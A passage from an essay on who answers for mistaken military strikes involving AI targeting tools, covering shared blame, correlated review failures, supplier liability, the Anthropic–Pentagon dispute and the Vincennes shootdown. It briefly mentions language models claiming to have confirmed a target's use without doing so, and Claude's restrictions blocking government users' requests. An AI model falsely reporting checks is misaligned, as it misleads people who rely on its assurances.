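The army as a whole comes much closer to meeting all three conditions. One of its analysts knew the age of the record, it could have ordered its contractor to change the screen, and its commander could have refused the strike. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right if it meets much the same conditions of moral judgment, information and control that List later set for AI. Even if the army did not itself "know" what one analyst knew, it could have set up a way to pass that knowledge on, which no individual in the case could have done alone.

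Neta Crawford's *Accountability for Killing* (2013) applies this kind of argument to civilian deaths in American wars after 2001. She separates true accidents from "systemic" collateral damage, the foreseeable result of an armed force's rules, weapons and procedures. No pilot intends these deaths, but the organisation can predict roughly how many there will be and can change its practices. After commanders in Afghanistan tightened the rules on airstrikes in mid-2009, the UN's count of civilians killed in air attacks by international and Afghan government forces fell from 359 that year to 171 in 2010. Other things changed in the war too, so the rules may not explain the whole fall.

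*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly argues that any accountability gap around AI results from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. This argument is persuasive for the harbour case, in which the army chose its database rules and software. It is less persuasive for a weapon that fails in a way no test could have revealed, unless the choice to use such a weapon was itself negligent.

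Critics worry that holding the organisation accountable will let guilty individuals escape blame. The Nuremberg judges said that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". Taddeo and Blanchard also think it unjust to blame a group when some of its members did not share its intentions. Their objection is a strong argument against punishing the members, but a much weaker one against making the army explain itself, pay compensation and change its rules.

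The table shows what each party would have to explain to outsiders under each model.

| Model | Analyst | Developer | Commander | Army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person accepts everything | Nothing | Nothing | The whole strike, including the others' mistakes | Nothing |
| Each answers for their own part | Leaving the old record in place | Hiding its age | Approving the strike without asking its age | Nothing |
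| The organisation answers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Why the information never reached the person who could refuse |

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

An army can use all three models for the same strike, and blaming the developer or the army need not reduce the commander's blame. Many people resist this because they think of blame as a fixed total to be divided. If it were, five people who shared a mistake equally would each bear 20% of the blame, and the commander could halve everyone's share by adding five more reviewers.

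Suppose two guards each have a key to a fire exit. Both leave their posts, a fire starts, and ten people die behind the locked door. Either guard could have saved all ten, so neither can claim to be responsible for only five deaths. Each is as much to blame as a guard with the only key would have been. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued more generally in 1985 that sharing responsibility with others does not in itself reduce one's own.

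Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, gives an example from the Iraq war. Private Steven Green and other soldiers left their post, raped a 14-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. On a mental-health screening form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". His leaders deserve serious blame for leaving him on duty, but their failures do not make Green any less guilty. Schieman concludes that Green's blame and his leaders' blame are largely independent of each other.

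Other people's conduct can still affect how much blame someone deserves. If the harbour analyst had falsified the date, a commander who checked it would have a good excuse, because the commander had acted reasonably. The analyst's blame would not in itself reduce the commander's. If the commander had also ignored a photograph of ambulances outside, both could be fully to blame.

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If the families' losses come to $10 million, they should receive only that amount, however many parties were at fault. Many legal systems let victims collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then seek contributions from the rest. When several states are responsible for one wrongful act, the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 similarly allow an injured state to invoke the responsibility of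 each, but not to recover more than it lost.

A human who makes the final decision must answer for it, but the people who supplied the list, wrote the software or set the pace may also have to answer for their parts. People who make the fixed-sum mistake overlook this, so a common defence of military AI, that a human makes the final decision, seems stronger to them than it is.

### Checks that fail together

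Armed forces often add reviewers to make mistakes less likely. Suppose three people review every target and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Of 1,000 civilian buildings wrongly listed as targets, all three reviewers would miss about one.

But if all three compare the target with the same outdated record, and they miss errors only when that record is wrong, they will all miss the same errors. The second and third reviewers will sign off without catching anything the first missed, so all three will fail together 10% of the time, and 100 buildings will get through.

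Most real reviews probably fall between these extremes. Let c be the share of errors that no reviewer can detect from the shared record, and m the chance that each reviewer independently misses any other error. Each reviewer's total miss rate is c + (1 − c) × m, which stays at 10% in this example. The chance that all three reviewers miss the same error is c + (1 − c) × m³.

| Errors hidden by the shared record | Missed by all three reviewers | Missed by all ten, with ten reviewers |
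|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even if only one error in 100 is undetectable from the record, the three reviewers fail almost 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding seven more reviewers barely helps, because the record would be their only source too.

Giving one reviewer a different source helps much more. If two reviewers use the stale record and the third uses new images and independently misses 10% of errors, the failure rate drops from 10% to 1%. Even a third reviewer who misses half of all errors would cut it to 5%, provided that the images fail for different reasons than the record does.

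Reviewers can also weaken a check by relying on one another. If three reviewers each relax and miss half of the errors because they expect the other two to be careful, 12.5% of errors will get past all three, even if their misses are independent. One careful reviewer who misses 10% would do better.

These figures affect who should answer. Each reviewer can truthfully say that they checked the building and the record agreed. Holland Michel describes how a faulty detection during analysis can lead planners to give a target the wrong military value and then assign forces to attack it. He argues that if the earlier people could not detect the fault, the person at the end could not be held responsible for it either. That may be right about the final approver, but whoever designed the review could have found out that all the checks drew on one database, as could the staff who organised the reviews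 before the Minab strike. In 2014 Thompson returned to the problem of many hands and emphasised responsibility for the design of an organisation's procedures. The calculation supports him, because the designer is often the only person in a position to see that the three checks rely on the same database.

### What companies know and can control

A company that supplies AI usually knows more than any commander about how its system was built and how it performed in tests, but it may know very little about the operation in which the system is used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one such company in unusual detail: Anthropic, whose Claude language models the Pentagon used. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The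 delivered model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only replace it with a new one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a model before approving it for use.

Anthropic therefore has its main chance to exercise control before the model enters the Pentagon's systems. It can train the model to behave in certain ways, warn customers about weaknesses and write limits into the contract, but it cannot enforce those limits by technical means once the model is in those systems. Anthropic is also only one of several suppliers. Palantir supplies the Maven targeting system that uses Claude, and according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, Claude relies on data that the Pentagon supplies. It is fair to hold such a company accountable for a weakness it hid or failed to test for, but not for an outdated record it never saw. Holland Michel adds that developers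 acting in good faith cannot be blamed for failing to fix a fault nobody knew about.

American law often protects military suppliers from liability. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

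The duty to warn is valuable because a supplier that conceals a known fault loses the protection, but a supplier that never looks for faults has nothing to disclose. The test is also hard to apply to AI. The army can specify the size of a hatch, but much of a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, and no specification describes it. If the army approved only an overall accuracy figure, a court might decide that it had not approved the design in enough detail to protect the supplier.

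Suppliers have a further defence when the harm happens in combat. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, relying on a rule that makes the government immune from claims over its forces' combat activities. It held that the companies could not be liable either. Such protection has some justification, because judges are badly placed to second-guess decisions in battle and suppliers would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But when both the government and its suppliers are immune, victims cannot question either of them in court.

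### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit how armed forces use their products. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon barred it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

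According to the district court, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

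Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would not have "any veto power" over the department. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars it from certain national security systems, and accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. An official alleged in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The official later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

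The Pentagon reasonably objected to real-time exceptions. A company executive who answered such a call would have authority over an operation while knowing little about the target, which would split the conditions for accountability even further. A limit fixed in a contract is different because both sides can examine it beforehand, and the government can buy from someone else if it disagrees. AFPI, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. It says the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

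AFPI's argument depends on officials answering for what they do. If the Pentagon takes full authority over how it uses a model, it should also give a full account when something goes wrong. As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab. Even if the company accepted every lawful use of its model, it would still have a duty to disclose what it knows about the model's failures.

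Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts, under different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law before her, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

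On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulation. Lin had read the evidence on refusals differently. The incident she discussed involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked to fix the problem.

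The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation may affect whether suppliers dare to set limits at all, but it will not decide who answers for a mistaken strike.

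Amodei's comments on the Minab strike show how little a supplier may know afterwards about its model's role. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reported in June on an interview in which Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said that Anthropic did not know what role Claude had played. He nevertheless thought that the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed, and that the use had not violated its policies. He added that policy had to stay with military decision-makers.

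The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether its principle was obeyed. Amodei may have relied on the Pentagon's general statements that people approve every strike. But even if someone approved this strike, their approval would not show whether Claude helped put the school on the list or whether anyone had time to question it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, also warned a workshop that officers may use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

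A supplier cannot correct a fault it never hears about. The Pentagon could keep its operations secret and still tell Anthropic or Palantir that a model had repeated an outdated label, or that users had treated the model's ranking as proof. Once told, the company could reasonably be required to explain a second mistake of the same kind.

### When the state answers

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It remains responsible for a wrongful attack even if no individual is guilty. It must stop the violation and make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. In the harbour case, the state's responsibility would not depend on whether the contractor was acting for it, because the army itself chose to rely on the software and fired the missile.

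The state is still responsible only if it breached international law. If the army had taken every feasible precaution and doctors had moved in an hour before the attack, the state would probably owe the families nothing. Even when a state has breached the law, it can be hard to find a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and foreign governments usually have immunity in national courts.

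States sometimes pay compensation without accepting responsibility. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA also dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, so both the state and some individuals faced consequences for the same mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting liability. These payments helped the victims, but a state that pays without accepting responsibility is only partly accountable.

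In 2016 Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having the intent or recklessness needed for a war crime. She proposed that states should be liable for such violations as "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea so that states would have to pay for civilian harm from any weapon, even in a lawful attack. She meant this liability to supplement criminal trials.

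Many countries treat dangerous civilian work in a similar way. A company that uses explosives to clear rock may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was, because it chose the risk and benefits from the work. The harbour clinic families would not need to prove which of five people was careless. The state would also have a reason to prevent the next mistake. If it owed $1 million for each death, even a ministry that cared only about money would spend up to $11 million a year on better records that prevented eleven deaths a year.

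Crootof's proposal has weaknesses. By the same calculation, a payment of $5,000 per death would justify spending only $55,000. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of continuing as before. And states would have to agree to the scheme, including those that fight most often and would pay the most. The proposal is still the best answer to cases where every individual has a good excuse, because it does not depend on finding a guilty person. It would need to come with a duty to investigate, because otherwise a state could compensate the parents in Minab without telling them why its forces attacked the school.

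## Why shared responsibility needs shared understanding

A state can compensate the families of the harbour clinic even if nobody in its chain of command knew what the others were doing. But an army can fairly ask individuals to answer jointly for an act only if they shared an understanding of what they were doing, who was doing which part, and what each relied on the others to check. If the army tells the intelligence officer, the legal adviser and the commander that they will answer together for the strike, each needs a way to find out what the others have left undone.

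To understand something in common, people must also know that the others understand it. Suppose all three have noticed that the harbour record is three years old, but none knows that the others have noticed. Each keeps quiet, assuming that one of the others has seen something newer, and takes the others' silence as reassurance. If the adviser says aloud that the record is three years old, nobody learns anything new about the building, but the others will expect anyone with a newer source to mention it. When nobody does, they know they have a problem. The adviser's statement makes the record's age what philosophers call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

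### Shared plans

The best-known account of acting together comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the example of two people travelling to Boston. They share an intention to go if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them go.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
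3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can find out that it is true.

The harbour staff meet the first condition, since they all intend the army to destroy an enemy communications post. They fail the third. The officer expects the analyst to confirm what the building is, but the analyst does not plan to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example of conflicting plans in which two people set out to paint a house, one intending to paint it green and the other purple. They will discover the conflict when they open the tins. When each person leaves a check to somebody else, there is no visible conflict, so the staff can carry out their plans without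 noticing the gap until the missile lands.

People can share a plan without sharing motives. Politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Likewise, a legal adviser who wants to avoid a violation and a commander who wants to move quickly can agree on who will check the building.

### Harm without a shared plan

Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary. Several philosophers have described people who seem jointly responsible without meeting those conditions.

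Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, imagine two robbers watching the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter and the other wants to rob the customers. Each robbery is too risky to attempt alone. Each robber notices the other, works out the other's plan and goes in without speaking, expecting the other to follow. They have no common goal, yet each knowingly helps bring about both robberies and is responsible for both. Blomberg and Hindriks think a shared intention would normally make the robbers more blameworthy, but they admit that some people to whom they presented the cases saw no difference.

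In another example, from Björnsson (2010), *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, three boat owners who do not even know about each other each pour leftover solvent into a lake, and all the fish die. The solvent from any two of them would have been enough, so none of the three could have saved the fish by acting differently. Almost everyone who heard the case from Björnsson still held all three responsible. His explanation is that the fish died because the three did not care enough. He thinks they could be responsible even if they did not know the solvent was deadly, as long as they ignored the warnings on the cans because they did not care enough. If they were ignorant for some other reason, they would have an excuse.

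*Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (2016) similarly argues that people who deliberately act together can be jointly responsible for what they do even if they lack common knowledge of one another's intentions.

These arguments show that people can share blame without having shared an understanding. If three reviewers each approve a file without opening it, they can all be to blame for the clinic, even though none knew the others were doing the same. Requiring a shared understanding would also reward a headquarters for keeping its staff apart.

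But the robbers and the boat owners each did something plainly wrong on their own. The harbour staff may not have, because relying on a colleague's check can be reasonable. How we judge the officer's conduct depends on what the officer had reason to believe about the analyst. A shared understanding of who checks what therefore determines which omissions each person can fairly be blamed for.

People who had the chance to reach a shared understanding and did not take it may also be at fault for that. Schmid argues in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* that even strangers can be collectively to blame for failing to act if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. Officers in one headquarters know more about their common task than strangers do, and they can ask each other questions. If the army gave them neither the time nor the means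 to ask, most of the fault lies with whoever organised the work.

### What teams need to hold in common

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, reached a similar requirement in a different way. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides "situation awareness" into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The harbour commander perceived a high score but did not understand that it was based on an old record, so he or she could not anticipate who would be in the building.

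Shared situation awareness is the extent to which team members have the same awareness of the things that more than one of them needs to know. For example, the legal adviser does not need to know the missile's fuel load, but the adviser, the officer and the commander all need to know the date of the record. Researchers can measure shared awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking everyone the same questions. They then compare the answers with one another to measure agreement, and with the simulation to measure accuracy.

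Shared mental models are lasting beliefs that team members share about how their equipment works and who does what. In an experiment that John Mathieu and colleagues reported in 2000, 56 pairs of students flew simulated combat missions. Pairs with more similar mental models tended to work together better and perform better. In a 2006 study by Bryan Edwards and colleagues, 83 pairs learned a complex computer game over two weeks. The accuracy of a pair's mental models predicted its performance better than their similarity did.

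*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for joint activity. Participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and maintain "common ground", the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The agreement, which is often unspoken, commits them to correct mistaken assumptions they notice and to tell the others if they themselves stop doing their part.

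A companion piece, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), shows how easily an unconfirmed agreement can fail. Bob does not know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. A friend arranges it, but Bob is unsure whether Alice has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he decides that she is lost and drives off, while she circles back to look for him. The harbour officer is in a worse position than Bob, because the analyst may not know that anyone is relying on them.

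Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process of testing and repairing beliefs. A message is effective only if the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and acts on it. A receipt showing that someone opened a file confirms only that they noticed it.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* warns that a common operating picture, the kind of shared display that Maven provides, is unlikely to be enough by itself to create shared understanding. During an American army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure they had seen it, because the display gave no sign of who had noticed.

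### What a machine can contribute

Armed forces often call people and AI systems a "human-machine team". In a preface to Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), *What, Why and When?*, Quentin Ladetto asks whether "team" is the right word when one member is a machine, since it usually implies solidarity and a shared goal. "Use" might be more accurate. The four requirements help answer this question, because machines can meet some of them and only imitate others.

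Engineers can let operators redirect a system by changing its limits while it runs, for instance by barring it from recommending any site within 200 metres of a school. A system can also be predictable if its software and operating conditions stay close to those in the tests. But *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* points out that making a system more adaptable can make it harder for people to predict.

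Common ground is harder to establish. When the article appeared in 2004, few systems could really understand signals from their users. Language models can now ask what an ambiguous message means, but they can also write "I have confirmed the building's use" without having confirmed it. An assurance from software is worth relying on only if a record shows what the software did, such as which image it opened and the date of that image.

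The agreement to work together is the requirement that machines can only imitate, because they cannot accept a duty as an officer does. Developers can still build in much of the behaviour that the agreement requires. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the features associated with machines, but in a targeting system this depends partly on design. Developers can make the software return "unknown" instead of a score when the latest evidence is too old, and testers can count how often it does so when it should.

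*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes giving every part of a system a fixed range of permitted actions. Each part refers anything outside its range to the part above it, and ultimately to a human leader. The paper argues that the leader can accept responsibility only if the screen presents the essential information, and it identifies a risk in screens that adapt to their users. If the harbour commander never looked at the dates of records, an adaptive screen might stop showing the dates.

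### Showing what nobody has checked

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build systems from the start so that users can see what a system is doing and will do next, and can redirect it. For example, when an airliner's automatic controls don't show what they are doing, they can compensate for ice on one wing so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the controls reach their limit. The pilots then have to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble.

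The harbour software compensated in a similar way, filling a gap in its evidence with an old record, and the resulting score looked like any other. An alarm for old records might help, but alarms with fixed thresholds tend to sound too early or too late. If the software flagged every record older than a month, staff might see flags on almost every site and stop reading the flags.

A better display would distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that nobody made. "No medical site found" is reassuring only if someone looked for one. The harbour file could have shown this:

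| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Use of the building | Communications post, last confirmed three years ago |
| New images | None requested |
| Public maps and websites | Not searched |
| List of protected sites | No match, list last updated 14 months ago |
| Basis of the score | Mainly the three-year-old record |
| Person who must confirm the use before launch | Nobody assigned |

The officer, the adviser and the commander could all see from this table that they were relying on a check nobody had made. If the display recorded who had read and acknowledged each line, each of them could also see that the others had the same information.

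### Experiments on transparency

Experiments suggest that showing people more about a system's reasoning can help them reject bad advice, but the choice of information matters. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed several unmanned vehicles through 24 simulated missions. For each mission, software recommended a first and a second plan, and its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. The display showed the plans alone, the plans with the software's reasoning, or the plans with the reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainties. Participants made better decisions when the display showed more, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

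*The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), by Julia Wright and colleagues, found that giving people more information did not always help them. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from route-planning software that was right 66% of the time. Those who saw the software's reasons made better decisions and were less likely to accept bad advice than those who saw only its suggestions. A third group, which saw the reasons and how long ago each report had arrived, did worse than the group that saw the reasons without the report times.

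This result suggests that putting dates on a screen will not solve the problem by itself, probably because the extra detail was ambiguous. Participants did not know how much an older report should count, and they had no way of getting a newer one. A date may be more useful if it comes with an instruction, such as a rule that nobody may approve a site until someone has confirmed its use within the past month.

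In a more recent experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft asked participants to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with the help of automated advice. When the display showed more of the basis for the advice, participants were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and they decided faster. Telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit. They followed the advice less when confidence was low, but this made them reject good advice as well as bad.

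Results from a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The unmanned-vehicle experiments may have gone better because their displays showed the facts participants needed to spot a mistake. Those experiments also tested one person with one system, whereas a headquarters must also pass a doubt from the person who has it to the person who can act on it.

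### The false picture aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world, and its sensors recorded the airliner's flight correctly. But the crew came to agree that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew had seven minutes and five seconds between first detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. American ships had instructions to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so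 the crew's first label for the airliner already implied a threat.

The next mistake concerned the aircraft's identification signal. The airliner transmitted a civilian code until the missiles hit, but one operator's equipment briefly registered a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the aircraft, so the signal probably came from a military plane on the ground. The military code appeared only once, but the operator announced an F-14, and the label went into the ship's system.

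Two people came close to correcting the F-14 label. The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable. The sailor missed it because the room was dark, the timetable used a different time zone and the flight was late, according to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018). Another officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the room questioned the label.

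In the last minute or so, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He repeated this whenever the communication circuit was free, because he feared the gun battle was distracting his superiors. His console would have shown a steady climb. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had concluded this independently. The senior air-defence officer passed the report to the captain, William Rogers, without looking at his own console, which would have shown the climb. He later said of the people reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them."

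The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what this officer told him. The large screens he and his senior staff used could not show altitude as it changed. The ship had sent ten radio warnings, none on air traffic control frequencies, and had received no reply. The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. When the missiles struck, the airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

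Investigators and historians have different explanations for the mistaken report that the airliner was descending. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously reject or distort information that does not fit. Cox describes how Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect an attack are less likely to question an answer that seems to confirm it.

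Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the crew of the *Vincennes* as rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system, Aegis. But Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to do that. The system had the aircraft's correct altitude and civilian code, but it did not show them where the captain was looking, and nobody pointed them out to him.

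### Agreement is not enough

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive, because the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship and ignoring warnings. Crist's view seems more persuasive, because the captain had held his fire for ten miles while he knew all of that, and the reported dive was the main change.

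Crowe also pointed out that a captain in battle has to rely on his team, because nobody can double-check every report. But a crew can decide in advance which reports need a second look, and Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm important ones, such as a change in altitude just before firing. Captain Rogers had unintentionally made such a check less likely when he moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him. An officer with only on-the-job training took over the post, and Crist concluded that this change removed a double check.

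Four people believed the airliner was descending, and their agreement probably made the claim more convincing than it should have been. Suppose two people each have an 80% chance of being right about whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. If they judge independently, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the second person repeats the first, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A commander who hears two matching reports therefore needs to know whether the second person looked at the data or only heard the first report.

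The crew met much of what the philosophical accounts require. They shared a goal, knew their roles and spoke openly about what they believed. Almost everyone in the room had the same understanding, but it was wrong. When a team agrees on a mistake, it lacks the reason to look again that disagreement would have given it.

Somebody therefore has to be able to challenge the shared understanding. In 2023, Nadine Bienefeld and colleagues reported on 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses who worked with an AI tool in a simulated hospital. In the better-performing teams, but not the weaker ones, members who drew more on the AI also raised more doubts and new hypotheses. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that speaking up caused the better performance, but it suggests that an AI system can prompt questions as well as suppress them.

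Little accountability followed the shootdown. The investigation cleared the captain and crew of culpable conduct. The Pentagon faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But the Defense Secretary told Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure he had imposed, according to a memorandum with the U.S. Department of Defense report.

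The best evidence against the crew's identification came from a nearby frigate, the *Sides*. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He aimed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. His radar showed it climbing gradually, and he concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its superior radar, had better information. A standing order to report any conflicting identification before another ship fired would have required him to tell the *Vincennes* anyway.

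## Assigning accountability before an operation and enforcing it afterwards

An order to report conflicting identifications helps only if a navy issues it before combat starts. If an armed force does not decide in advance who must check a target, who may refuse it and who will answer for a mistake, its people have to work this out during combat.

### Who answers under current rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated by the Pentagon in January 2023. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. After a bad strike, investigators would know which officials had accepted the weapon's risks. But software that recommends a building to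 a person as a target is not a weapon, so the harbour system would not have needed this approval. The boundary is also in dispute. Noah Tan complained in Just Security in July 2026 that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 promises "single accountable leaders" for seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One project will develop AI agents for managing battles, including the steps that lead to an attack. The leaders must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary, who will also receive figures on how fast they deploy their systems. They are therefore accountable mainly for speed of delivery. The memorandum does not hold them accountable if forces strike a clinic on their software's recommendation.

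Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and created a board that can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board could apparently waive the reviews required by Directive 3000.09, because the directive is a policy rather than a statute.

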